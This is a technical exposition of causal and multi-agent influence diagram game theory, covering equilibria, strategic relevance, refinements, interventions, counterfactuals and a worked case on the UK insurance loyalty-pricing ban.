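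Relations can also express other assumptions about behaviour. One relation could list all rules within some small ε of the best expected utility, which would describe an agent that accepts any good enough rule. Another could require an agent to act at random.

A policy profile that satisfies every relation is a *rational outcome*. If each agent has one decision and plays best responses, the rational outcomes are exactly the Nash equilibria. Each rational outcome turns the game into a different Bayesian network, so the share of workers who go to university, for example, can be 0%, 25% or 100%.

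Evidence can rule out some of the equilibria. Observing a graduate rules out those in which nobody goes, so the graduate's expected utility is either 4 or 7/2. Learning that the worker's rule is to go regardless of temperament is more informative than seeing that one action, because it leaves only 7/2.

Some statements hold in every rational outcome, such as that the firm's expected utility is 1/2. For others, we can ask whether they hold in at least one outcome, give upper and lower bounds, or assign probabilities to the outcomes. Those probabilities have to come from outside the game. Even a small game can have many equilibria. One about military deterrence in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) has eight. In one equilibrium, the defending side makes an explicit threat when it is strong and a vague one otherwise.

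The set can also be empty. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Suppose also that the rationality relations allow only deterministic best responses. Each player always has a best response to the other's rule, but whichever sides they show, the loser would have won by showing the other side, so no pair of deterministic rules satisfies both relations. If the players can randomise, an equilibrium exists in which each shows heads with probability one half.

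### Strategic relevance

An agent does not always need to know every other decision rule. Koller and Milch say that a decision D′ is *strategically relevant* to D, or that D *relies on* D′, if changing only the rule at D′ can make an optimal rule at D suboptimal.

Their graphical test, *s-reachability*, uses d-separation:

1. Give D′ an extra parent, which stands for its decision rule.
2. Take the utilities of the agent who makes decision D, keeping only those that D can affect.
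3. Check whether D and the agent's observations at D d-separate the extra parent from those utilities. If they don't, D′ may be relevant to D.

In the job-market game, the firm's rule is relevant to the worker because of the path Π₂ → D₂ → U₁, which the worker's observation of T does not block. The worker's rule is relevant to the firm, even though the firm sees whether the worker went to university, because the path Π₁ → D₁ ← T → U₂ has a collider at D₁, and observing D₁ opens it. The firm has to know which workers go to university before it can learn anything about temperament from a degree. Koller and Milch make the same point with a card game. One player sees a card and bets, and the other, who sees only the bet, has to know how the first player bets on good and bad cards.

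The test is sound and complete in the same sense as the tests for one agent's incentives, so a decision can still be irrelevant under particular payoffs when the graph allows it to be relevant. If the firm gained 1 from hiring a lazy worker instead of losing 2, it would hire everybody and could ignore the worker's rule.

Hammond and colleagues extend the test from decision rules to all mechanism variables and show that its result depends on the rationality relation. If rationality only requires a best response, the proportion of hard-working workers is relevant to the worker's rule. If all workers were hard-working, any plan for lazy workers would count as a best response, because nobody would ever carry it out. Strategic relevance excludes this kind of dependence by requiring a sensible choice even in situations that have probability zero. A worker who already knows their temperament and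 the firm's rule does not need to know the proportion to make that choice, so it is not strategically relevant to them.

### Solving a game in parts

A *relevance graph* contains only the decision rules, with an arrow from each rule to every rule that relies on it. (Koller and Milch drew the arrows the other way in their 2001 paper.) If the graph has no loops, we can solve the game one decision at a time.

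In one of Koller and Milch's examples, Alice wants a view of the ocean from a patio she may build, but a tree in her neighbour Bob's garden is in the way. She first decides whether to poison the tree. Bob cannot see whether she did, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he decides whether to call a tree doctor. Alice then finds out whether a doctor came and decides whether to build the patio.

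Alice's decision whether to poison the tree relies on Bob's rule for calling a doctor, because a doctor might save it. Bob's decision does not rely on hers, because the tree's chances depend on how sick it is and whether a doctor comes. Bob can see how sick it is, so he knows everything that matters to his decision even though he doesn't know everything that has happened. We can therefore work out Bob's rule first, then Alice's rule for building the patio, and finally whether she should poison the tree.

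If the relevance graph has loops, we group the decisions that rely on each other, directly or through others, and solve one group at a time. Koller and Milch tested this on a game about a road being built from north to south. Each landowner along it chooses what to build after seeing what was built on the two plots immediately to the north, and cares about what the neighbours build to the north, to the south and across the road. Each decision relies on the ones to the south and across the road, but not on those to the north, which the owner has already seen. Each group therefore contains the two decisions for a pair of plots that face each other.

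With three types of building and only four plots, the game tree has 6,561 endpoints, and a table of all strategy combinations would have about 4.7 × 10²⁷ entries. Koller and Milch's method solved the game for 34 plots, whose tree would have 3⁶⁸ endpoints, in about an hour and 21 minutes. The savings depend on the game's structure, and a simple MAID can be exponentially larger than the tree if the available moves depend heavily on earlier ones.

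### Observations that agents can ignore

We can also simplify a game by deleting information links that agents don't need. With one agent, a link is useless if the observation has no bearing on the agent's utility. With several, an observation that affects nobody's payoff can still matter because another agent might act on it.

Milch and Koller (2008), in *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios*, illustrate this with a robot that wants to eat at the same restaurant as a film star, who wants to avoid the robot. Both can see which of two restaurants has the prettier sign, though neither cares about the sign itself. If either might choose by the sign, the other cannot safely ignore it. A procedure that deletes useless information links one at a time therefore cannot remove either agent's link to the sign. Milch and Koller instead delete all the information links and put back only those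 that an agent would have a reason to use. The links to the sign stay deleted, because neither agent gains by looking at it if the other doesn't.

Every equilibrium of their reduced game is also an equilibrium of the original, but the reverse is not true. Agents can sometimes coordinate using an irrelevant signal, and deleting the links removes the equilibria that depend on it. Milch and Koller found games in which the lost equilibrium was the best one for every agent. Real agents may be using the signal, so deleting the links can affect causal predictions as well as speed.

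### Subgames and empty threats

A Nash equilibrium can depend on a threat that an agent would not want to carry out. Game theorists rule out such threats by looking at *subgames*, parts of a game that can be solved independently of the rest. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) introduced subgames for MAIDs.

A subgame must include every variable whose mechanism is relevant to a decision in the subgame, and every variable on a directed path between two others in the subgame. We fix the variables outside it at particular values. The subgame is *feasible* if some policy profile gives those values a positive probability. A *subgame perfect equilibrium* is a policy profile that is a Nash equilibrium in every feasible subgame.

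The original job-market game has no subgame smaller than itself, because each side's rule relies on the other's. Hammond and colleagues therefore consider a variant in which the firm cares only about whether the worker went to university, so an arrow from D₁ to U₂ replaces the one from T to U₂. The path Π₁ → D₁ ← T → U₂ no longer exists, and observing D₁ blocks the new path Π₁ → D₁ → U₂. The firm's decision no longer relies on the worker's rule, so the firm's decision and utility form a subgame for each value of D₁.

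To put numbers on this, suppose the firm gets 3 for hiring a graduate, −2 for hiring a non-graduate, −1 for rejecting a graduate and 0 for rejecting a non-graduate. The variant then has two families of Nash equilibria:

- Everybody goes to university, and the firm hires all graduates and at most 3/5 of any non-graduates.
- Nobody goes, and the firm rejects all non-graduates and would hire at most 1/5 of any graduates.

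When nobody goes to university, both sides get 0. Workers stay away because the firm would probably reject them even with a degree. But this threat is not credible, because a firm that met a graduate would get 3 by hiring and −1 by rejecting. The firm must therefore hire in the subgame that follows university and reject in the one that follows no university. All workers then go to university, which gives them 7/2 on average and the firm 3. This is the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

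The corresponding game tree has no smaller subgames. The tree branches on temperament before the firm decides, and the firm cannot tell which branch it is on, so no part of the tree containing its decision can be separated from the rest. In the MAID, the missing arrow from T to U₂ shows that the firm does not need to know the temperament, but in the tree this appears only as payoffs that happen to be equal. Hammond and colleagues prove that every subgame of a tree has a counterpart in the matching MAID, while the MAID may have more subgames.

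### Allowing for mistakes

Subgame perfection can still leave implausible equilibria. Hammond and colleagues show this with two warehouse robots. Robot one moves quickly or slowly, and may break things if it moves quickly. Robot two sees which it does and decides whether to patrol for breakages, which can get in robot one's way. Their expected payoffs, robot one's first, are:

| | Robot two patrols | Robot two does not patrol |
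|---|---|---|
| **Robot one moves quickly** | 2, 5 | 4, 4 |
| **Robot one moves slowly** | 1, 5 | 2, 6 |

In one Nash equilibrium, robot one moves quickly and robot two plans to patrol whatever robot one does. Subgame perfection rules this plan out because patrolling after a slow move would give robot two 5 instead of 6. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, robot two patrols only if robot one moves quickly. Robot one then gets 2 at either speed, so it can still move slowly in a subgame perfect equilibrium.

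*Trembling hand perfection* requires an equilibrium to be the limit of equilibria in games where agents make every possible mistake with small probability. If robot two mistakenly fails to patrol with probability ε after a quick move, robot one's payoff from moving quickly rises to 2 + 2ε. If robot two mistakenly patrols with probability ε′ after a slow move, robot one's payoff from moving slowly falls to 2 − ε′, so robot one moves quickly.

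This refinement gives the same results in a MAID as in a game tree. It removes the empty threat in the variant of the job-market game, because a few workers now go to university by mistake and the firm does better by hiring them. MAID subgames also rule out that threat, and they let us solve the firm's decision without considering anyone's mistakes.

Neither refinement eliminates any of the three families of equilibria in the original job-market game, so the worker's expected utility could still be 5, 4 or 7/2. When nobody means to go to university, for example, the few who go by mistake could be mostly hard-working or mostly lazy. Different assumptions about their mistakes can justify any way the firm treats graduates.

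### Memory and the existence of equilibria

John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if agents can use *mixed policies*. An agent with a mixed policy randomly chooses a complete plan for all its decisions before the game begins. The policies in a MAID are *behavioural*, which means the agent randomises separately at each decision. The difference can matter only for agents with more than one decision, and whether it does depends on what they remember.

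An agent has *perfect recall* if, at each decision, it observes all its earlier decisions and everything it observed when making them. Any mixed policy then has a behavioural policy that produces the same probabilities, so an equilibrium in behavioural policies always exists.

A weaker condition, which Hammond and colleagues credit to Milch and Koller, is enough. An agent has *sufficient recall* if the relevance graph for its own decision rules has no loops. If all agents have sufficient recall, the game has at least one subgame perfect equilibrium in behavioural policies, which we can find by solving the subgames from the smallest up.

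Perfect recall implies sufficient recall, because an agent that sees its earlier decision and everything it saw when making it does not need to know the earlier decision rule. But an agent can have sufficient recall without perfect recall. Suppose an agent sees X when choosing A, but later sees only A when choosing B. Forgetting X violates perfect recall, but if the agent's payoff depends only on A and B, forgetting X does no harm and the agent has sufficient recall. In this example, some mixed policies have no behavioural equivalent, but an equilibrium in behavioural policies still exists.

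Without sufficient recall, a game may have no Nash equilibrium in behavioural policies. Hammond and colleagues give an example with the following structure, though the payoffs here are illustrative. Player one chooses left or right twice, and forgets the first choice before making the second. Player two sees neither choice and guesses a side. If the two choices differ, player one loses 2. If they match, player one loses 1 when player two guesses the side correctly and wins 1 otherwise. Player two's payoff is the negative of player one's.

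Player one's two rules rely on each other, because each choice should match the other. Let p and q be the probabilities of choosing left the first and second time. The argument that no equilibrium exists in behavioural policies has two parts:

- If player two always guesses the same side, player one's best response is to choose the other side both times. Player two would then want to switch, so player two must randomise.
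- Player two is willing to randomise only if two lefts are as likely as two rights, so pq = (1 − p)(1 − q), which gives p + q = 1. The choices then differ with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least 1/2, and player one loses at least 1 on average. Choosing the less likely guess both times would lose nothing on average, so player one would want to change policy.

A mixed policy avoids the problem. Player one tosses a coin before the game to decide whether to choose left twice or right twice, while player two guesses each side half the time. Both then get 0 on average, and neither can do better.

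This game also shows that the definition of a rationality relation affects which profiles count as rational outcomes. Suppose every choice and guess is "left" with probability 1/2. Player one loses 1 on average, but cannot do better by changing either of their two decision rules alone. Each decision rule is a best response to all the others, so the profile is a rational outcome under the relation given earlier. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because player one would gain by changing both rules together.

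Mixed policies complicate graphical reasoning because the initial coin toss makes player one's two choices dependent, although neither has an arrow to the other. To represent this dependence, we would have to add the coin as a common parent, and the extra paths can make more decisions relevant to each other. Hammond and colleagues construct a game with four agents in which this removes every subgame perfect equilibrium, even in mixed policies. For agents who forget, Fox uses mixed policies and also two types of correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal coordinates decisions.

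## Interventions when agents may adapt

The arrows between mechanism variables show how a change in one part of a game can alter behaviour in another. Whether behaviour changes depends on what the agents know when they choose their policies. For example, the two firms with a shared project would abandon it only if they heard about A's new customer before choosing their policies.

### Before or after the agents choose

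Hammond and colleagues distinguish two kinds of intervention. A *post-policy intervention* happens after the agents have fixed their policies. To find its effect, we solve the original game and then intervene, in Pearl's usual way, on the causal Bayesian network that each rational outcome produces. Agents know about a *pre-policy intervention* before they choose their policies, so we change the game first and then solve it.

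The mechanised graph can represent both kinds of intervention. A post-policy intervention acts on a variable in the lower layer, such as whether a worker goes to university. Its effects follow the arrows of that layer, so no decision rule changes. A pre-policy intervention acts on a mechanism variable in the upper layer, and its effects pass through the rationality relations. If the mechanism is a parameter variable, we replace a probability table or a payoff function. If it is a decision rule variable, we replace the agent's rationality relation with a new one, which may fix a single rule for the agent or only limit the rules the agent can choose from.

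In both cases the answer is a set with one member for each rational outcome:

{P^π(x_I) : π ∈ R(M_I)},

where R(M_I) contains the rational outcomes of the game after intervention I. If I is post-policy, these are the same as the rational outcomes of the original game.

Hammond and colleagues describe the two kinds of intervention as essentially equivalent when there is only one agent, but the system that recommends posts shows that they can differ even then. Suppose political posts start winning over only a fifth of indifferent users, down from half. A system without this information keeps showing everyone political posts and gets 4.64 clicks per user, while one with it matches posts to users' tastes and gets 5.2.

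"Pre-policy" and "post-policy" describe whether the agents know about an intervention when they choose their policies, regardless of when it takes place. Suppose a firm wrote its hiring rule in the spring, and a government held a lottery for university places that autumn. The lottery is pre-policy for the firm if the firm had read the announcement before writing the rule. A lottery that has run for years is post-policy for a firm that has never heard of it.

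The pre-policy calculation also assumes that the agents have settled into an equilibrium of the new game, so it does not cover the period when they are still learning how the others will respond.

### Three questions about the job market

In the job-market game, the worker's expected utility is 5 in the equilibria where nobody goes to university, 4 where half of the hard-working workers go, and 7/2 where everybody goes. Observing that a worker went to university rules out the first case, so the possible expected utilities are 7/2 and 4.

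Suppose somebody forces the worker to go to university and the firm does not know. This is the post-policy intervention do(D₁ = university), which cuts the arrow from temperament to D₁. The firm keeps its old hiring rule. University lowers the worker's payoff by 3/2 on average, and a job raises it by 5. In the equilibria where some or all workers already went to university, the firm hires every graduate, so the worker's average payoff is 7/2. In the equilibria where nobody went, the firm never expected to meet a graduate and may hire one with any probability q from 0 to 1, so the average payoff is 5q − 3/2. Hammond and colleagues list only the endpoints, −3/2 and 7/2, but every value of q belongs to some equilibrium, so the average payoff can also take any value between them.

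In the third case, the government announces a lottery that sends each worker to university with probability 1/2, whatever their temperament. The firm knows that a degree no longer indicates temperament. Half of graduates and half of non-graduates are hard-working, which is above the one third that makes hiring worthwhile, so the firm hires everybody. The worker's expected utility is 5 − 1/2 × 3/2 = 17/4. This is the only answer, although the original game had several.

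The lottery also shows how observing a rule differs from imposing one. The original game has no equilibrium in which workers choose to go with probability 1/2 regardless of temperament. We therefore cannot ask what follows from learning that they use this rule, but we can ask what would happen if a government made them use it.

The same interventions can have quite different effects if the firm does not know about them. In this table, q is the chance that the firm hires a graduate when nobody used to go, and y (at most 3/5) is the chance that it hires a non-graduate when everybody used to go.

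| Worker's expected utility | Nobody used to go | Half of hard-working workers went | Everybody went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker observed at university | Impossible | 4 | 7/2 |
| University forced, firm unaware | 5q − 3/2 | 7/2 | 7/2 |
| University forced, firm aware | 7/2 | 7/2 | 7/2 |
| Lottery, firm unaware | 7/4 + 5q/2 | 15/4 | 7/4 + 5y/2 |
| Lottery, firm aware | 17/4 | 17/4 | 17/4 |

Workers never do worse if the firm knows about the intervention, and in most cases they do better. An unaware firm may keep rejecting people because of a signal that is no longer informative.

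### Which answer to report

When equilibria give different answers, the bounds on the answer can be too wide to be useful. If workers are forced to go to university and the firm doesn't know, the bounds on the worker's utility are −3/2 and 7/2. But a post-policy intervention leaves all the policies in place, so we can compare the worker's utility before and after the intervention within each equilibrium. It falls from 5 to at most 7/2 if nobody used to go, falls from 4 to 7/2 if half of the hard-working workers went, and stays at 7/2 if everybody went. Forcing workers to go to university without telling the firm therefore never benefits them on average, which the bounds alone would not show.

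We cannot make this comparison for pre-policy interventions, because the agents could move from any old equilibrium to any new one. To be sure of an improvement, we have to compare the worst new outcome with the best old one. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) applies this standard to a job market in a town where everybody is hard-working and both the firm and the workers know it. The firm then hires every worker in every equilibrium. In the original game, it also hires everybody in two of the three families of equilibria, but in the third, where half of the hard-working workers go to university, it hires only 85% of workers. The hiring rate in the town is therefore always at least as high as in the original game. (The paper gives 90% instead of 85%, but 90% is the figure for hard-working workers alone.) The announced lottery fails the same test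 on workers' utility, because it gives them 17/4, which is less than the 5 they get in the original game when nobody goes to university.

We could instead average over the equilibria using prior probabilities, but the sign of the lottery's effect can then depend on the prior. If the three families are equally likely, the worker's expected utility before the lottery is about 4.17, and the lottery raises it by about 0.08. If the family in which nobody goes has probability 1/2 and the others 1/4 each, the worker's expected utility before the lottery is 4.375, and the lottery lowers it by 0.125.

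Data can sometimes replace the prior. Counting the workers at university would identify the family of equilibria. But no amount of data from a market without graduates would identify q, because q describes what the firm would do in a situation that never arises there, so the effect of secretly forcing workers into university could still be anywhere between −3/2 and 7/2.

### Four basic operations

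Interventions in games can involve more than setting a variable. A regulator might hide information, introduce a tax or bring in a new participant. Mishra and colleagues show that we can build any intervention on a causal game from four operations:

- replace the distribution of an ordinary variable, possibly giving it different parents;
- replace a mechanism variable's value or, for a decision rule, its rationality relation;
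- add an ordinary variable;
- remove an ordinary variable.

To prove the theorem, we turn one game into another by adding every variable of the new game, removing every variable of the old one, and then attaching the new rationality relations. Replacing a distribution is a removal followed by an addition, and Mishra and colleagues list it separately only for convenience. The theorem guarantees that the four operations cover every possible intervention, but it does not help identify which interventions anyone could carry out, because its general method is to rebuild the whole game.

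Changing the lower layer of the graph can remove arrows in the upper layer. Suppose a law hides degrees from the firm, which deletes the arrow from D₁ to D₂. This closes the path that made the worker's rule relevant to the firm, so the firm can ignore that rule.

If both sides know about the law, the firm hires everybody, because half of all workers are hard-working. Nobody then has a reason to go to university, so workers get 5. The firm gets 1/2, as it did in every equilibrium of the original game, so it loses nothing by not seeing degrees.

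Mishra and colleagues also measure how hard it is to break a dependency between two mechanisms. Their measure is the smallest number of ordinary variables we would have to intervene on to close every path responsible for the dependency. For the firm's dependence on the worker's rule, the number is one, because every such path enters D₁.

### Interventions that only some agents know about

A worker may have another job offer unknown to the firm, while the firm may have new hiring quotas unknown to the worker. Each change is pre-policy for the agent who knows about it and post-policy for the other.

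Mishra and colleagues handle such cases by applying the changes in sequence. We apply changes until the game matches one agent's beliefs, solve that game, and fix the agent's policy. We then apply or undo changes until the game matches the next agent's beliefs, and continue until every agent has a policy. Finally, we apply the changes that no agent knows about. A suitable sequence always exists, because we can undo every change one agent knew about before applying those the next agent knows about. An agent who knows about every change is in the pre-policy case, and an agent who knows about none is in the post-policy case.

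One example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which Alice and Bob each decide whether to stay silent or confess. If both stay silent, each serves one year in prison. If both confess, each serves two. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves five. Confessing is better for each of them whatever the other does, so both confess and serve four years in total.

Suppose only Alice learns that both prisoners will go free if both stay silent. Mutual silence and mutual confession are now both equilibria of the game as she sees it. If she picks between them at random, she stays silent half the time, while Bob always confesses. The expected total sentence is 1/2 × 5 + 1/2 × 4 = 4.5 years, so the offer of shorter sentences has made the prisoners worse off.

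This result holds only if Alice thinks that Bob has heard the offer too. If she knew that he had not, she would expect him to confess and would confess herself, to serve two years instead of five. To predict an intervention's effect, we may therefore need to know both who knows about it and what each agent believes about the others' knowledge.

### Commitment

An agent can sometimes gain by fixing its own decision rule in advance. Mishra and colleagues take an example from Letchford and Conitzer, in which a leader chooses top or bottom and a follower chooses left or right. The leader's payoffs come first:

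| | Follower chooses left | Follower chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader chooses top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Leader chooses bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Top is better for the leader whatever the follower does, so the follower expects top and chooses left, and the leader gets 2. If the leader instead commits to bottom and the follower knows it, the follower chooses right. The leader then gets 3 and the follower gets 2, so both gain.

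In the mechanised graph, the commitment is a hard intervention on the leader's decision rule. It cuts the arrows into Π₁ but keeps the arrow from Π₁ to Π₂, so the follower still responds to the leader. A promise that the leader could break would leave the arrows into Π₁ in place and would not change the outcome. Once the follower had chosen right, the leader would rather switch to top and get 4, and a follower who thought this possible would go back to left.

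The leader can do better still by committing to a random choice. If the leader plays top with probability p, the follower expects p from left and 2(1 − p) from right, so it chooses right when p is below 2/3. The leader then expects 3 + p, which is 3.5 for a fair coin and approaches 11/3 as p rises towards 2/3. At exactly 2/3 the follower is indifferent, and the leader expects 11/3 if the follower chooses right but only 5/3 if it chooses left. The leader's best commitment makes the follower worse off, with an expected payoff of 2/3 instead of the 1 it would get without any commitment.

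If the leader commits to bottom in secret, the follower still expects top and chooses left. The leader then gets 1, which is worse than not committing, because commitment helps the leader only by changing the follower's response. (Mishra and colleagues give the leader's payoff as 2, but that is the payoff from top.)

### A ban on charging loyal customers more

Hammond and colleagues apply pre-policy interventions to the UK market for home insurance. Insurers attracted new customers with low prices and raised the price at each renewal, so customers who did not shop around paid more. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the industry, proposed to stop insurers from charging renewing customers more than new ones. It expected fewer people to switch insurer, switchers to pay more, renewing customers to pay less, and customers overall to be better off.

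The model has two insurers and a customer who already has a policy with one of them. Hammond and colleagues use data from 2013 to 2018:

- A policy costs the insurer £206 to provide and is worth £296 to the customer.
- Switching costs the customer £38 in time and trouble.
- 72% of customers are "savvy" and will switch if it pays. The other 28% never switch.

They also assume that 60% of customers start with insurer one. Each insurer knows which insurer a customer started with, but not whether the customer is savvy.

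Without the ban, competition pushes the price for new customers down to £206. Renewing customers pay £244, the highest price at which savvy customers gain nothing by leaving. An insurer could charge £296 and keep only the customers who never switch, but it would then earn £25 per existing customer (0.28 × £90) instead of £38. Customers get a net benefit of £52 whether or not they switch.

The insurers know about the ban before they set prices, so it is a pre-policy intervention. It shortens each insurer's list of possible pricing rules to those that ignore whether the customer is new. Hammond and colleagues give these results, with the customer's average benefit rounded to the nearest pound:

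| | Price for new customers | Price for renewing customers | Average benefit to customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | £206 | £244 | £52 |
| Ban | £288 at insurer one, £250 at insurer two | The same | £23 |
| Ban, and free switching for savvy customers | £224 | £224 | £72 |

In this model the ban more than halves customers' benefit. An insurer can no longer offer a low price to its rival's customers without also offering it to its own, including those who would never leave. It therefore competes less for new customers. If the regulator removes switching costs as well, savvy customers leave for a small saving, and competition returns.

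However, neither pair of prices after the ban is an equilibrium with these data. At £288 and £250, insurer one's savvy customers are indifferent about leaving. If they stay, insurer two gains by charging £249 and attracting them. If they leave, insurer one gains by charging £287 and keeping them. Similar reasoning rules out every other pair of fixed prices, so the insurers would have to randomise their prices.

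The conclusion about the ban still holds, because the reported prices are about the lowest that either insurer would charge. Insurer one has too many customers of its own to gain from undercutting insurer two. Insurer two can therefore charge its own customers £296 and earn an average of 0.4 × £90 = £36 per person in the market. Even with all the savvy customers, which would give it 83.2% of the market, it would need to charge about £250 to earn as much. Insurer one can then charge £287 without losing anybody. Customers' average benefit is at most about £24.

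Free switching also helps customers less than the table suggests. If both insurers charged £224, either could win all the savvy customers by charging £223. With randomised prices, the insurers earn about £15 and £14 per customer in the market. The total benefit is £90, so customers keep about £61. This is less than the £72 in the table but more than the £52 they had without the ban.

The estimated effect on switching depends even more on the assumptions. Before the ban, savvy customers are indifferent between staying and leaving, so Hammond and colleagues allow 0%, 28.8%, 43.2% or 72% of customers to switch. After the ban, they allow 0% or 43.2%. Weighting these possibilities equally, they find that the ban reduces switching from 36% to 21.6%, a fall of 14.4 percentage points. Without equal weights, the change could range from a fall of 72 points to a rise of 43.2. An insurer losing indifferent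 customers would cut its renewal price by £1 to keep them, so 0% is the only stable figure of the four before the ban.

### What happened after the real ban

The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices market study* led to proposals in September 2020 and final rules in May 2021. The ban took effect in January 2022 for home and motor insurance. The FCA also made it easier for customers to cancel automatic renewal, so the actual policy was between the model's two interventions.

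FCA economists later studied the results. Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*, used a sample of about 10% of customers at 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers, from 2019 to early 2024. Average home insurance prices, not adjusted for inflation, were:

| | Before the ban | After the ban |
|---|---|---|
| New customers | £176.64 | £222.36 |
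| Existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 |
| Difference | £95.38 | £49.17 |

The model correctly predicted that new customers would pay more. It also implied that renewing customers would pay at least £6 more, but their average price hardly changed during a period of high inflation. The FCA investigated insurers whose margins still rose with each renewal and concluded that most were not breaking the rules. For example, people who choose an insurer for reasons other than price are more likely to stay, and insurers may charge them a higher margin from the start.

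These averages do not isolate the effect of the ban, because repair costs and other prices were rising too. Chan and colleagues therefore compared groups of policies according to how steeply insurers had raised margins with each year of renewal. If the ban lowered prices, it should have lowered them most in the groups where margins had risen most steeply. They estimated that the ban reduced the average price of motor insurance by £6.63 per policy (95% confidence interval £0.68 to £12.59), and found no statistically significant effect on average home insurance prices. The home insurance result supports neither the savings that the FCA expected nor the loss of about £29 in the model, though it does not rule out an effect too small or variable for the method to detect.

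Switching changed little. The share of home policies that customers did not renew went from 26% in 2020 to 25% in 2022. It rose among recent customers and fell among long-standing ones, as the FCA had expected.

Insurers' ability to adapt also makes the ban harder to evaluate. The FCA's *Technical Annex* (2025) to the evaluation reports that many insurers changed their pricing before the official start date, so the data from before that date already include some of the response to the ban. The comparison between groups of policies has a similar weakness, because an insurer that had never raised prices at renewal could charge more once its rivals stopped offering cheap introductory deals. Its policies would then no longer show what would have happened without the ban. According to the annex, both problems could bias the estimates.

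Insurers may also have responded in ways the model leaves out. Chan and colleagues describe how an insurer could run several brands, attract customers to one with low prices, raise that brand's prices for everybody once it had grown, then start again with another. An insurer could also launch a cheap basic policy for new customers and relabel its existing policy as a premium one. The number of basic car insurance policies on one comparison website almost tripled after the ban, although rising living costs may have increased demand for them. In the causal game, an insurer decides only a single price, so solving the game again after the intervention could not have predicted either tactic.

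## Counterfactuals in games

A worker who did not go to university may wonder what would have happened if they had. To answer this in an ordinary causal model, we update the background variables on what happened, make the change and recompute the outcome. In a game, this calculation needs a function for every decision, but a decision rule gives only the probability of each choice. If the game has several equilibria, we also have to decide how far we can use evidence about the one the agents actually played to infer what they would have played in the hypothetical world.

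### Decision rules as functions plus noise

Suppose a firm hires 80% of graduates and 50% of non-graduates, choosing at random within each group. It hired a particular graduate. Would it have hired the same person without the degree? The answer depends on how the firm randomises. In each of these cases, the random numbers are uniform between 0 and 1:

| Random numbers | Hires a graduate if | Hires a non-graduate if | Chance that a hired graduate would have got the job without the degree |
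|---|---|---|---|
| One number, E | E ≤ 0.8 | E ≤ 0.5 | 0.5/0.8 = 62.5% |
| One number, E | E ≤ 0.8 | E > 0.5 | 0.3/0.8 = 37.5% |
| Two independent numbers, E and E′ | E ≤ 0.8 | E′ ≤ 0.5 | 50% |

All three methods produce the same decision rule. Hiring records cannot distinguish them, because each applicant either has a degree or does not, and an experiment that assigned degrees at random would have the same problem. If the firm uses a program, its code may show which method is right. Hammond and colleagues propose a standard construction for cases where nobody knows how the agent randomises.

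In their construction, the exogenous variable of a decision D is a whole collection of independent random variables, one for each decision rule π and each context pa that the agent might observe:

P(E^{π,pa} = d) = π(d | pa), and D ← E^{π,pa} for the rule in use and the context observed.

We can picture a table of actions drawn at random in advance, with a row for each decision rule and a column for each context. The agent controls only the row, by choosing a decision rule. The context it observes determines the column, and it takes the action in that cell. Averaging over the draws recovers the original probabilities, so expected utilities and equilibria stay the same.

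If a counterfactual changes neither the agent's rule nor what it observes, the agent takes the same action as before. If either changes, the action comes from a different cell and is independent of the original draw. The hired graduate would therefore have had a 50% chance of getting the job without the degree.

Independence between rules can give odd results. Suppose the firm had hired 90% of graduates instead of 80%. Under the construction, a graduate hired under the 80% rule would have had a 10% chance of rejection under the 90% rule. With a single number and a threshold that moves from 0.8 to 0.9, the same graduate would certainly have been hired. The single number seems more natural for a firm that ranks its applicants, and independence for one that draws lots each time. Hammond and colleagues note that many other constructions would also reproduce the decision rules, and present theirs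 as a particularly simple one.

The choice matters less in the job-market game. In every equilibrium, each side randomises in at most one of the two situations it could face. For example, in the equilibria where half of the hard-working workers go to university, the firm hires every graduate and 80% of non-graduates. So a rejected non-graduate would certainly have got the job with a degree, however the firm randomises.

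### Carrying evidence about the equilibrium across

With the functions in place, Hammond and colleagues apply Pearl's three steps to every equilibrium consistent with the evidence. Let π be the policy profile in the actual world, π′ the one in the counterfactual world, z the evidence and I the intervention. Each permitted pair (π, π′) gives one answer:

∑ₑ P^{π′}(x_I | e) × P^π(e | z),

where e ranges over the settings of the exogenous variables. (If those variables are continuous, the sum becomes an integral, and a randomised intervention brings in additional noise of its own.) The evidence updates the noise under the actual policies, and the counterfactual policies then determine what follows from it.

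Agents do not know about a post-policy intervention when they choose their policies, so π′ is the same as π. For a pre-policy intervention, some agents may choose differently, and Hammond and colleagues describe two ways to decide which pairs (π, π′) to allow. Under the *simplicity principle*, we allow any equilibrium of the changed game to be paired with any equilibrium of the original game. Under the *closest possible world principle*, we keep as many of the actual decision rules as we can.

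The two principles diverge when an intervention affects only part of a game. In the earlier example, two firms each decide whether to join a shared project. Both may join, both may work alone, or each may join with probability 3/4. Suppose a supplier also decides, without seeing the firms' choices, whether to build a factory. The factory costs 12 and earns 10 if both firms join and nothing otherwise, so the supplier never builds it. The firms' payoffs do not depend on the supplier.

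We see both firms join. What would the supplier have earned if the government had announced in advance a subsidy that cut the cost of the factory to 4?

- **Keeping the firms' rules.** The subsidy gives neither firm a reason to change its rule, so both would still have joined. If they always join, the supplier builds the factory and earns 10 − 4 = 6. If each joins with probability 3/4, both join with probability 9/16, which makes the factory worth an expected 10 × 9/16 − 4 = 1.625, so the supplier builds it in this case too. The firms' random draws are also the same as before, so they both join and the supplier again earns 6.
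- **Recomputing every rule.** The firms could now be in any of their three equilibria. The supplier could still earn 6, but it could also expect 1.625 if the firms switched to randomising, or get 0 if they switched to working alone.

Recomputing discards what we learned about two firms that have no stake in the subsidy. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but use the simplicity principle by default because it is easier to apply and closer to earlier work on causal models with loops.

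They also give an algorithm for the closest possible world principle. It first keeps every decision rule that the intervention does not change directly and cannot reach along the arrows between mechanisms. It then goes through the remaining rules, one group of mutually dependent rules at a time, and keeps a group if its set of rational responses is the same in both worlds. For example, a subsidy that cut the factory's cost only to 11 would reach the supplier's rule but leave it unchanged, because building would still lose money.

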